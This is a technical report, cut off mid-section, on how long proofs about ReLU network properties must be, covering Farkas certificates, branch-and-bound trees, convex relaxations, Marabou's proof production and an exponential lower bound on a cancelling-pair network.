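# How long must proofs about ReLU networks be? Size lower bounds for branch-and-bound, cutting planes and resolution

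## What counts as a proof that a ReLU network has a property?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically, and not only test, that a trained network behaves acceptably on a whole range of inputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives two standard examples: an image classifier should keep its answer when a few pixels change, and a collision-avoidance network for aircraft should turn right when another aircraft approaches from the left. Verifiers work with partial requirements like these because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. The range of inputs is nearly always infinite, so a program that reports that a requirement holds needs an argument covering all of them. That argument is a proof, and its length can be studied. Proof complexity, which Cook and Reckhow (1979) established in its present form in *The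 Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, studies how long the shortest proof of a statement must be in a given format.

### A network with two neurons

A ReLU network is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), to the sum s. The output neuron usually leaves its sum as it is. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, requires all weights and biases to be rational numbers, so the network can be given to a verifier as a finite string. "Polynomial time" and "short proof" are defined relative to the length of that string.

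The property is that the network's output stays at or below a given threshold τ for every input in a given box, which specifies an interval for each input. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses this definition. The definition also covers comparisons between outputs. For example, "class A never loses to class B" means that the score of B minus the score of A stays at or below zero, and one more linear output neuron can compute that difference.

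Here is a network small enough to treat by hand. Its numbers are chosen for illustration and come from no publication.

$$s_1 = 2x_1 - x_2, \qquad s_2 = x_1, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_2)$$

The box is −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the property is y ≤ 1.5.

A neuron is in its active phase if its sum s satisfies s ≥ 0, so that it outputs s, and in its inactive phase if s ≤ 0, so that it outputs 0. At s = 0 both phases give the output 0. A neuron is unstable if its computed bounds allow both phases. On this box s₁ ranges from −3 to 3 and s₂ from −1 to 1, so both neurons are unstable. If x₁ ranges only from 0.75 to 1, then s₁ lies between 0.5 and 3 and s₂ between 0.75 and 1. Both neurons are then stably active, and the network computes y = −x₂. In deeper layers, the computed bounds usually overestimate the true range, so a neuron can count as unstable even though it never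 changes phase on the box.

Adding up the separate bounds does not prove the property. ReLU(s₁) is at most 3 and −2 ReLU(s₂) is at most 0, which gives y ≤ 3. No input reaches both bounds, because the first requires s₁ = 3, and therefore x₁ = 1, while the second requires s₂ ≤ 0, and therefore x₁ ≤ 0. The true maximum of y is 1, for instance at x = (0, −1). The margin is the distance between the true maximum and the threshold, which is 0.5 here.

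### A counterexample is easy to check

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or returns a counterexample. If the threshold in the example is lowered to 0.9, the property fails, because the input (0.5, −1) gives s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, hence y = 2 − 1 = 1. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network and looking at the output, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out.

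Inputs are real numbers, so a counterexample could have too many digits to check quickly. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the search for counterexamples lies in the class NP, but they did not bound the number of digits. The literature missed this gap for some years, until Sälzer and Lange (2022) supplied a bound in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. Roughly, their argument fixes a phase for every neuron. On the inputs that produce those phases, the network is a linear function and the conditions on the inputs are linear inequalities, so the question becomes a linear program, which is a search for the best value of a linear function under linear constraints. Linear programs with rational coefficients have optimal solutions of polynomial size, so if a counterexample exists, one with polynomially many digits exists too. A list of phases can also serve as the witness, because linear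 programming recovers an input from it in polynomial time.

Nothing comparable exists for the answer "the property holds". A million evaluations with y ≤ 1.5 leave infinitely many inputs unchecked, so a proof must cover whole regions of inputs at once.

### Farkas certificates

Return to the threshold 1.5 and suppose that some input violates the property while the first neuron is active and the second inactive. With these phases y equals 2x₁ − x₂, so the input satisfies three inequalities:

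$$2x_1 - x_2 \ge 1.5, \qquad -x_1 \ge 0, \qquad x_2 \ge -1.$$

The first inequality expresses the violation (with ≥ in place of >, which makes the refutation stronger), the second the inactive phase, and the third the box. When we multiply them by 1, 2 and 1 and add, the left sides cancel and the right sides sum to 0.5. The input would therefore have to satisfy 0 ≥ 0.5, which is impossible. The multipliers (1, 2, 1) are a Farkas certificate, a list of non-negative numbers that combine linear inequalities into a contradiction. The reader can check them without knowing how anyone found them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution.

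Two neurons have four combinations of phases. A certificate for each of them completes the proof:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output y | Inequalities with their multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | −x₂ | 1·(−x₂ ≥ 1.5), 1·(x₂ ≥ −1) | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| active | inactive | 2x₁ − x₂ | 1·(2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.5), 2·(−x₁ ≥ 0), 1·(x₂ ≥ −1) | 0 ≥ 0.5 |
| inactive | active | −2x₁ | 1·(−2x₁ ≥ 1.5), 2·(x₁ ≥ 0) | 0 ≥ 1.5 |
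| inactive | inactive | 0 | 1·(0 ≥ 1.5) | 0 ≥ 1.5 |

Actual verifiers store the same thing in a slightly different form, as equations Ax = 0 with a lower and an upper bound on every variable. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) states the lemma for this form: either a solution exists within the bounds, or there is a vector w for which wᵀAx is negative at every x within the bounds, although the equations force it to be zero. The second row of the table becomes the single equation y − 2x₁ + x₂ = 0 with the bounds y ≥ 1.5, x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ −1. The multiplier −1 turns its left side into −y + 2x₁ − x₂, which is at most −1.5 + 0 + 1 = −0.5. Multipliers of equations may have either sign, and the bounds replace the other two multipliers used before.

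Verifiers compute in floating-point arithmetic, and rounding can make them report that a property holds when it doesn't. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) gives this as one reason to have verifiers emit certificates, which a much simpler program then checks by recomputing the linear combinations.

### Proof systems and proof size

The table is an example of a more general notion of proof. Cook and Reckhow define a proof system for a set L of true statements as a function f, computable in polynomial time, that maps strings onto L. A string x is then a proof of the statement f(x). *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (Krajíček, 2019) gives an equivalent version closer to ordinary usage, in which a proof system is a polynomial-time test that takes a statement and a candidate proof and accepts or rejects. The test must never accept a candidate proof of a false statement, and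 it must accept at least one string for every true statement.

Tables like the one above meet these conditions, with L the set of all true triples of network, box and threshold. The checker confirms that every combination of phases has a row, that the multipliers are non-negative and that the sums come out as claimed. Farkas' lemma supplies the missing rows for any property with a positive margin. (At margin zero, y ≥ τ does have a solution, and the certificate must use the strict inequality y > τ and end in 0 > 0.)

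The checker must run in time polynomial in the combined length of the statement and the proof. The definition does not require the proof to be short, and this report is about how short it can be. The size of a proof is the number of symbols in it. For tables and for the trees that branch-and-bound verifiers produce, we can count rows or nodes instead, because a Farkas certificate for one combination of phases needs only polynomially many symbols.

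With n neurons, the table has 2ⁿ rows, so every true property has a proof of roughly that size. The table has only 4 rows when n = 2, but when n = 300 it has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proof sizes of interest lie between a polynomial bound and this exponential upper bound.

### Three meanings of "hard"

People who call verification hard may mean that the decision problem is NP-hard, that some verifier was slow, or that the shortest proof in some format is long. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another.

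NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short witness that one can check quickly. "Does the output exceed τ somewhere in the box?" is such a question, and its witness is a counterexample. Sälzer and Lange prove that questions of this kind are NP-complete, meaning they are as hard as anything in NP. Unless P = NP, no algorithm answers them in polynomial time on all networks. This does not show that any particular network is difficult, and a good verifier could still be fast on most of the networks that people train.

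A slow run shows only that one program was slow on one input. The program may have examined the neurons in an unlucky order, and it might have finished in seconds with a different one.

A lower bound on proof size means that every proof of a given family of true properties, in a given format, is long. It also limits how fast any program can write proofs in that format, because writing N symbols takes at least N steps. This holds whether a neural network or an oracle picks the next neuron to examine. Robere, Kolokolova and Ganesh (2019), in their slides on proof complexity and solvers, draw the same conclusion for exponential-size proofs and the best possible heuristic.

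The converse fails, because short proofs can exist and still be hard to find. Robere and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Atserias and Müller that, in the proof system called resolution, finding a proof even polynomially close in length to the shortest one is NP-hard. A lower bound also doesn't apply to a program whose reasoning does not fit the format. If P were equal to NP, the exponential lower bounds for resolution would still hold, and a fast algorithm would use some other form of reasoning. The bounds concern only properties that hold, so they don't limit how quickly a lucky search can find a counterexample.

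### What follows if NP differs from coNP

The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" answer has a short witness. The question "Does the output stay at or below τ on the whole box?" is coNP-complete because the opposite question, whether the output exceeds τ somewhere in the box, is NP-complete.

Restricting the networks helps little. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness using only one hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that the problem remains hard with two layers and one output for every input region that contains an open set. For deep networks with at most four neurons per layer, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that searching for violations is NP-complete. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), deciding whether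 such a network with a single input stays at or above 1/2 on the interval from 0 to 1 is already coNP-complete. Limiting the number of ReLUs does help, since Sälzer and Lange obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of them.

All of this assumes exact rational arithmetic. The classification changes for networks that run in fixed-width machine arithmetic. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a PSPACE-completeness result for specifications about bit vectors, and PSPACE is presumably a still harder class.

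If some proof system had a polynomial-size proof of every true ReLU property, each proof would be a short, quickly checkable witness that the property holds, so the problem of deciding whether a property holds would be in NP. Since this problem is coNP-complete, every other problem in coNP would also be in NP, and NP would equal coNP. Therefore, if NP differs from coNP, then for every proof system and every polynomial there is a true ReLU property whose shortest proof exceeds the polynomial bound. Cook and Reckhow made this argument for tautologies, the propositional formulas that are true under every assignment, but their definition of a proof system covers any set L, and the same argument applies to ReLU properties.

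The conclusion applies even to proof systems that nobody has invented yet, but it is rather limited. It depends on an unproved assumption, although Krajíček reports that most researchers consider a system with short proofs of all tautologies unlikely. It gives proof lengths greater than any polynomial, but not necessarily exponential, and it does not identify a specific network that requires such long proofs.

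Lower bounds for particular systems avoid these defects, but each covers only one system. Cook and Reckhow could already cite a few restricted systems without short proofs of all tautologies, and Haken later proved an exponential bound for resolution without any assumption about NP or coNP. Proving such a bound requires examining what a single step of the format can do. This is trivial for the table of phases, because each row covers one combination, so the table has 2ⁿ rows for every network, even when the property is obvious. A format that merges rows can give shorter proofs. In the example, when the first neuron is inactive, y = −2 ReLU(s₂) ≤ 0 whatever the phase of the second, so the last two rows can become one. Branch-and-bound trees merge rows in this way, which makes it harder to prove that a tree must be large.

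## How does a branch-and-bound run become a certificate?

Branch-and-bound also produces merged rows, but it starts with the whole box as a single case and divides a case only when a quickly computed bound on the output fails to prove the property. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) showed that this one procedure covers several earlier verifiers, including the logic-based tools Reluplex and Planet. For a property y ≤ τ, it works as follows.

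1. Compute an upper bound on y over the current case. To do this, replace each unstable ReLU by linear inequalities that its graph satisfies (a relaxation) and solve the resulting linear program.
2. If the bound is at most τ, close the case.
3. Otherwise evaluate the network at some inputs in the case. If one of them gives y > τ, return it as a counterexample and stop.
4. If none does, split the case in two and go back to step 1 with each part.

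The cases form a tree with the whole box at its root. A split can fix the phase of one unstable neuron, which gives a ReLU-splitting tree, or cut the box along one input coordinate, which gives an input-splitting tree. Neuron splitting always terminates, because once every phase is fixed, no neuron is relaxed and the linear program is exact. In the worst case the tree has 2ⁿ leaves, one for each combination of phases.

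### The triangle relaxation

Let s be the input of an unstable ReLU, z its output, and l ≤ s ≤ u the computed bounds, with l < 0 < u. The standard relaxation, which Planet introduced, consists of three inequalities:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge s, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l}.$$

The first two hold for every ReLU. The third describes the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. Together the inequalities enclose the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that this triangle is the smallest convex region containing the graph. No further linear inequality in s and z alone can therefore tighten it. The triangle still contains points that no ReLU produces, which makes the bounds loose.

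Mixed-integer solvers relax a ReLU to the same triangle. They encode the ReLU with an extra variable δ, which is 1 in the active phase and 0 in the inactive phase, and the inequalities z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ uδ and z ≤ s − l(1 − δ). If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it leaves exactly the triangle, as Gokavarapu also shows. A solver that branches on δ therefore builds a ReLU-splitting tree.

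### One split worked by hand

This example uses the two-neuron network from the first section again, with s₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, s₂ = x₁ and y = z₁ − 2z₂. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, and the property is y ≤ 1.5. The calculations that follow are not taken from a publication.

At the root, s₁ lies between −3 and 3, so the upper side of its triangle is z₁ ≤ (s₁ + 3)/2 = x₁ − x₂/2 + 1.5. For the second neuron we add z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ x₁, which gives 2z₂ ≥ x₁. Then

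$$y = z_1 - 2z_2 \;\le\; x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + 1.5 - x_1 \;=\; 1.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 \;\le\; 2.$$

The bound 2 is above the threshold, and no other multipliers can improve it. The point x = (0, −1) with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0 satisfies every inequality of the relaxation and reaches y = 2. The real network outputs only 1 there, because s₁ = 1, so the point is no counterexample either. (Reluplex used a weaker relaxation with z ≤ u in place of the sloping side, and here it would give a root bound of 3.)

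So we split on the first neuron. If it is inactive, then z₁ = 0 and y = −2z₂. A violation would need −2z₂ ≥ 1.5, and adding twice z₂ ≥ 0 gives 0 ≥ 1.5. If it is active, then z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, and a violation would satisfy

$$2x_1 - x_2 - 2z_2 \ge 1.5, \qquad z_2 - x_1 \ge 0, \qquad x_2 \ge -1.$$

The multipliers 1, 2 and 1 cancel the left sides and leave 0 ≥ 0.5. Both leaves are now closed, and the certificate consists of one split and two lists of multipliers, (1, 2) and (1, 2, 1). The second neuron is still unstable in both leaves, but its phase doesn't have to be fixed because the proof uses only the two lower sides of its triangle.

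Splitting on the second neuron first is worse. The point x = (0, −1), z₁ = 2, z₂ = 0 has s₂ = 0, so it remains feasible in both children, and both keep the bound 2. Each child then needs a split on the first neuron, so the tree has three splits and four leaves, which correspond to the four rows of the original table.

This comparison assumes that the verifier keeps the bounds −3 and 3 from the root. Bunel and colleagues recommend recomputing bounds after a split, since narrower intervals give smaller triangles, though they note that recomputing them all can take more time than it saves. In the example, it would be worth the time. Once the second neuron is inactive, x₁ ≤ 0, so s₁ ≤ 1 and the output cannot exceed 1. In the other child, s₁ ≥ −1, and the smaller triangle lowers the bound to exactly 1.5, which is just enough. With recomputed bounds, one split is enough whichever neuron comes first,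 so the size of the smallest tree depends on what the format allows at a leaf.

### What a checker reads

A checker first confirms that the constraints at the root of the tree match the network, the box and the threshold. At each split, it confirms that the two children are the two phases of one neuron and adds the corresponding equations and bounds to its list of constraints. At each leaf, it recomputes the stored combination and checks whether the result is a contradiction.

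The checker solves no linear programs and makes no choices. It visits every node once, and checking a leaf takes at most about one multiplication per non-zero coefficient in the constraints. The number of these coefficients depends mostly on the network, so for a given network the number of arithmetic operations grows linearly with the number of nodes and stored vectors. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) adds that checking needs no division, which makes it numerically more stable than solving.

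Some leaves do use the sloping side of a triangle. For these, the checker also needs a proof of the bounds l and u, because a wrong bound would make the inequality false. Gokavarapu uses an entailment certificate for this, a list of non-negative multipliers that combine known inequalities into the claimed one. For the bound s₁ ≤ 3 above, multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 and −x₂ ≤ 1 by 1, then adding, gives 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3. If all the numbers are fractions, a checker can do this arithmetic without rounding.

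Gokavarapu also proves that a leaf with d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, however many bounds and cuts the verifier has added, because some d + 1 of its inequalities already contradict each other. The active leaf above has three variables (x₁, x₂ and z₂), so it needs at most four, and it uses three. The paper contains theorems and worked examples but no experiments. One example contains an error that shows why certificates need a checker. To refute z₁ + z₂ ≥ 7/12, the paper gives the multipliers (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which leave −x₁/4 − x₂/4 uncancelled, so its own checking algorithm would reject them. The multipliers (1/4, 1/4, 1, 1, 1) work.

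### Proof trees in Marabou

Marabou is a complete verifier built around the simplex method for linear programs. In 2022 *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* extended it to write certificates, which, as far as its authors knew, no neural network verifier had done before. The certificate is a copy of the search tree. Each inner node records the neuron that Marabou split, and each leaf holds a Farkas vector or, if a variable's lower bound is plainly above its upper bound, just that variable's name.

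A simplex run tightens many bounds, often thousands, and derives each from earlier ones. Storing a proof for each would take too much memory, and most of these proofs would not be used in the final contradiction. Marabou instead keeps two vectors per variable, one deriving its current lower bound from the original equations and one its current upper bound, and updates them whenever a bound improves. With n variables and m equations, this takes on the order of n·m numbers, regardless of how many bounds the run tightens. When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the difference of its two vectors is the Farkas vector for the leaf.

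Some deductions are not linear combinations. In the example with the second neuron inactive, multipliers can prove s₁ ≤ 1 but not z₁ ≤ 1, because the triangle from the root still allows z₁ = 2 at s₁ = 1. The step to z₁ ≤ 1 uses the fact that a ReLU's output never exceeds a non-negative upper bound on its input. Marabou's trees record such steps as bound-tightening lemmas. Each lemma contains the vector that proves the first bound and the name of the rule that yields the second, taken from a fixed list built into the checker. The checker then takes the new bound as given throughout the subtree below.

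The 2022 experiments used 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for airborne collision avoidance, with four properties each. Marabou proved 113 of the 180 properties, and its proofs contained over 1.46 million leaves, about 13,000 per proof. Producing certificates slowed it by 5.7% on average. The checker rejected 77 leaves in 16 proofs. The logic solver cvc5, whose arithmetic is more reliable, then proved each of these 77 cases in under 20 seconds. The verdicts were therefore right, and only the stored vectors were faulty, probably because of rounding.

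Later work has tried to make the checker more trustworthy. The Imandra checker in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* replaces floating-point numbers with arbitrary-precision ones, which makes it slower. Its successor, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), has a machine-checked proof that any refutation it accepts rules out a counterexample. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, this certified checker has yet to be extended to bound-tightening lemmas. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) notes that the verifier can produce certificates with only some of its features, so a run that produces one may have to do without some optimisations.

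### How large the certificates are

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* measured certificates from Marabou on six benchmark suites by counting their vectors, one for each leaf and one for each lemma, and then shrank the certificates. Its first algorithm starts at a leaf and finds which bounds the leaf's vector uses. If a lemma supplied one of those bounds, the algorithm marks the lemma as needed and repeats the analysis on the lemma's vector. Marabou can delete any lemma that no such search reaches.

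A second algorithm uses the slack in a leaf's contradiction to drop lemmas. A leaf that ends in 0 ≥ 0.5, for example, would still be a contradiction if its bounds were slightly weaker. The algorithm computes how much slack the leaf would lose without each lemma, then drops the lemmas with the smallest loss first, for as long as enough slack remains. In the hand-worked leaf with z₁ ≤ 1, dropping the lemma would restore the old bound z₁ ≤ 3 and use 2 units of slack. Only 0.5 is available, so the lemma has to stay.

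The table gives averages before and after both algorithms, over the queries that every compared method solved. Checking times are for properties that hold.

| Benchmark | ReLU neurons | Vectors before | Vectors after | Reduction | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 82% | 66.4 | 7.8 |
| cersyve, control systems | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 69% | 13.8 | 2.6 |
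| CORA, digit images | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 82% | 1,633 | 266 |
| MaxLeaky, wine types | 64, plus 48 other units | 55,343 | 34,853 | 37% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Robotics, navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 69% | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| SafeNLP, text | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 82% | 5.9 | 1.0 |

Deleting unused lemmas accounts for most of the gain. On ACAS Xu it removes 80% of the vectors, and the slack argument raises that to 82%. The paper's conclusion reports that the first algorithm gives an order-of-magnitude reduction on several benchmarks, but on these averages the factor is at most 5.1, or 5.7 with both algorithms. Verification takes longer, by 24% on CORA and by 11% or less elsewhere. CORA is also the suite where checking had taken longer than verification, at 1,633 seconds against 1,278.

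These averages leave out the hardest queries. The original version of Marabou exhausted its 16 GB of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Deleting unused lemmas during the run eliminated these failures and raised the number of proved properties from 82 to 107, though 29 queries then hit the five-hour limit. For the proofs that finished, the certificates are far smaller than the full table of phases.

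*PICID* (2025) uses the certificates to derive conflict clauses, which record phase combinations that cannot contain a counterexample, and attaches a minimised proof to each. It plots the number of proved properties against the sum of verification and checking time, so extra checking time offsets any time saved in the search. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose verifying a smaller network that over-approximates the original, and adding a separate proof that it does so. They expect much shorter certificates but had not yet evaluated the method.

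### The smallest tree

Proof minimisation deletes lemmas but never a split or a leaf, since a proof has to refute every leaf of its tree. Minimisation therefore cannot shrink a proof below its number of leaves. Elboher and colleagues point out that the size of Marabou's certificates depends heavily on the number of splits.

The branch-and-bound tree is the proof, and different branching choices give different proofs of the same property. A lower bound for branch-and-bound is therefore a bound on the size of the smallest tree over all branching choices, given a format that fixes which inequalities and lemmas a leaf may use. We can measure size in splits, leaves or nodes, because a binary tree with k splits has k + 1 leaves and 2k + 1 nodes.

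The measurements above give only upper bounds on this minimum. The 52,890 vectors for an average ACAS Xu proof come from one verifier with one branching heuristic, and a much smaller tree may exist for the same property. The minimum was easy to find in the two-neuron example. The root bound fails, so at least one split is necessary, and splitting on the first neuron is enough. With hundreds of neurons, there are too many trees to find the minimum by trying them all.

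## How do gaps in convex relaxations determine the size of the tree?

A leaf closes only if its relaxation is tight enough, and this condition is the same in every tree. We can therefore prove that every tree needs many leaves by showing that any leaf that closes covers only a small part of the box.

Let M be the true maximum of the output over the inputs in a leaf, and R the maximum that the relaxation allows. The relaxation error is R − M. The leaf closes when R ≤ τ, that is, when the error is at most τ − M. If the leaf contains an input that maximizes the output over the whole box, τ − M is the margin of the property. Leaves where the output stays lower can close with a larger error.

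In the two-neuron network from the first section, the root has R = 2 and M = 1, so the error of 1 exceeds the margin of 0.5. Splitting on the first neuron reduces the error to 0 in both leaves.

### The single-neuron barrier

The best bound from triangles comes from a single linear program that contains the triangles of all neurons. This program is too slow for many verifiers, which use propagation instead. They write the output as a linear expression in the last layer's neurons, replace each neuron with a linear bound in terms of the previous layer, and repeat until only the inputs remain. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, explain that this amounts to dropping some of the program's inequalities. Dropping inequalities cannot lower a maximum, so propagation cannot give a better bound than the linear program. The program's optimum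 is the convex relaxation barrier, a limit on every method that relaxes each ReLU separately as a function of its own weighted sum.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, introduced the barrier and measured how much verifiers could improve before reaching it. They solved the relaxed problems exactly for networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR), some trained normally and some trained to resist small input changes. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared the results with those of existing fast verifiers and of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's gradient towards a counterexample. A network's true robustness lies between what a verifier can prove and what an attack fails to break. Solving the relaxed problems exactly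 did little to narrow this gap.

A gap to an attack could also mean that the attack is weak. In a report published by NeurIPS (2019), a referee of the paper mentions a further comparison with an exact mixed-integer method, which does not have this ambiguity. If the triangles cause most of the error, a better solver for the same linear program won't help, and a verifier has to split neurons or use a different relaxation.

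### Including the weighted sum

The triangle relates a neuron's output z only to its weighted sum s, and does not account for s being a sum of several inputs, each with its own bounds. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues instead take the convex hull (the smallest convex region containing a set) of all points (x, z) with x in a box and z = ReLU(w·x + b). This keeps the two lower sides of the triangle, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s, and replaces the upper side with a family of inequalities.

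To write them down, let pᵢ be the end of input i's interval at which wᵢxᵢ is smallest, and qᵢ the other end. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of the weighted sum when the inputs in I are at their p ends and all others at their q ends. Each set I with ℓ(I) ≥ 0, together with one further input h that would make ℓ negative if it joined I, gives the inequality

$$z \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i (x_i - p_i) \;+\; \frac{\ell(I)}{q_h - p_h}\,(x_h - p_h).$$

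We can apply this to the neuron with s₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ in the two-neuron network (the calculation is not taken from a publication). Here p = (−1, 1) and q = (1, −1). With I empty, ℓ is 3, and with only x₂ in I it is 1. In both cases adding x₁ makes it negative, so there are two inequalities:

$$z_1 \le 1.5x_1 + 1.5, \qquad z_1 \le 0.5x_1 - x_2 + 1.5.$$

Their average is z₁ ≤ x₁ − x₂/2 + 1.5, which is exactly the sloping side of the triangle, so together they are at least as strong. At x = (0, −1), where the triangle allowed z₁ = 2, the inequality on the left allows only 1.5. We also know that 2z₂ ≥ 1.5x₁, from 1.5 times z₂ ≥ x₁ plus 0.5 times z₂ ≥ 0. Therefore

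$$y = z_1 - 2z_2 \le 1.5x_1 + 1.5 - 1.5x_1 = 1.5,$$

and the property holds at the root without any split. The tighter relaxation reduces the smallest tree from two leaves to one.

The gain can be much larger. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that for neurons with n inputs, the two upper bounds on z at a single point can differ by an amount proportional to n. The number of inequalities can also grow very fast. A neuron with d non-zero weights has at least d of them and at most ⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉), which is 1,847,560 for d = 20. A verifier never has to list them all, because an algorithm that runs in time linear in n finds the one that a given point violates most. Certificates also stay short, because by Gokavarapu's theorem a leaf needs only one more inequality than it has variables, and the checker can rebuild each inequality from I and h.

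In Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' experiments, a propagation algorithm using these inequalities verified more cases than the best possible algorithm restricted to triangles could. The barrier therefore applies to relaxations that use only s and z, and even a method that treats one neuron at a time can get past it.

### A network on which every tree is exponential

Some networks gain nothing from this. The cancelling-pair network has n inputs between −1 and 1 and the output

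$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i) - x_i\bigr).$$

If xᵢ is positive, the terms are xᵢ − 0 − xᵢ, and if it is negative, they are 0 + xᵢ − xᵢ, so the output is always 0. (In a strictly layered network, a stable neuron ReLU(xᵢ + 1) can carry the last term.) The property is y < 1/4, so each leaf has to refute y ≥ 1/4. Since M = 0 in every leaf, every leaf has the same margin and needs an error below 1/4. The calculations in this subsection were done for this report and do not come from a publication.

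Write aᵢ for the relaxed value of ReLU(xᵢ) and bᵢ for that of ReLU(−xᵢ). On the full interval, the triangles give aᵢ ≤ (xᵢ + 1)/2, bᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≥ −xᵢ. Hence

$$a_i - b_i - x_i \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - |x_i|),$$

and the point xᵢ = 0, aᵢ = 1/2, bᵢ = 0 reaches the maximum of 1/2. The pairs share no variables, so their errors add up and the root bound is n/2. For n = 20 the relaxation allows an output of 10, while the network outputs 0.

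**Splitting neurons.** Suppose the decisions leading to a leaf fix neither neuron of pair i. Decisions about other neurons don't restrict xᵢ, so it still ranges from −1 to 1, and recomputing the bounds leaves both triangles unchanged. Setting all inputs to 0, aᵢ to 1/2 and every other neuron to 0 satisfies all constraints of the leaf, because an input of 0 is compatible with both phases. This gives y = 1/2, so the leaf cannot close. A leaf can therefore close only if the decisions leading to it fix the signs of all n inputs.

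There are 2ⁿ inputs whose coordinates are all −1/2 or 1/2, and each reaches exactly one leaf. No leaf that closes can contain two of them, because any two differ in the sign of some coordinate, so the tree has at least 2ⁿ leaves. For n = 20, the network has only 40 unstable neurons, but the tree has at least 1,048,576 leaves. The bound is exact because splitting on ReLU(xᵢ) for every i gives a tree with exactly 2ⁿ leaves, all of which close.

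**Splitting inputs.** Suppose instead that a leaf is a box in which xᵢ ranges from −l to u, with l and u both positive. At xᵢ = 0 the sloping side now allows aᵢ = lu/(l + u). If the box contains two of the 2ⁿ inputs, they differ in some coordinate i, so l and u are both at least 1/2. Since lu/(l + u) grows with l and with u, it is at least 1/4, and the relaxation contains a point with y ≥ 1/4. Each box that closes therefore contains at most one of these inputs, so the tree again has at least 2ⁿ leaves. Cutting every coordinate at 0 achieves this number.

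Both arguments assume that the verifier computes neuron bounds from the box and the splits alone. Some verifiers also tighten bounds using the assumed violation y ≥ 1/4. If only one pair is undecided, the violation requires (1 − |xᵢ|)/2 ≥ 1/4, so |xᵢ| ≤ 1/2. This shrinks the triangles, and repeating the step closes the leaf. If two pairs are undecided, either one can account for the whole violation, so the triangles do not shrink. The tightening therefore reduces the number of leaves by at most a factor of 2, leaving at least 2ⁿ⁻¹. Relaxing each ReLU jointly with its weighted sum does not help either, because each of these neurons has a single input, and for a single input the convex hull of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues is the triangle.

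The same calculation shows how the margin affects the size of the neuron-splitting tree. A leaf with k undecided pairs has an error of k/2. When the property is y < τ, the leaf can close if k < 2τ, and it then contains up to 2ᵏ of the 2ⁿ inputs. For n = 20 and τ = 5, a leaf can close with up to 9 pairs undecided, so the smallest tree has 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves.

A relaxation that treats both neurons of a pair together completes the proof at the root, without branching. Every real input satisfies ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ) = xᵢ. This equation is linear in xᵢ and the two neuron outputs, so it also holds throughout the convex hull of the pair's values, and summing it over all pairs gives y = 0. Checking the equation takes two cases per pair, one for each sign of xᵢ, or 2n for the whole network. The tree needs 2ⁿ cases because it considers every combination of signs across the pairs.

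### The limits of joint relaxations

A multi-neuron relaxation constrains several neurons at once. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) asked whether a strong enough one could make splitting unnecessary. They studied the tightest possible relaxation that treats layers one at a time, which takes the convex hull of all combinations of each layer's inputs and outputs. It requires a great deal of computation for a large network.

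Their example has inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and a layer with two neurons:

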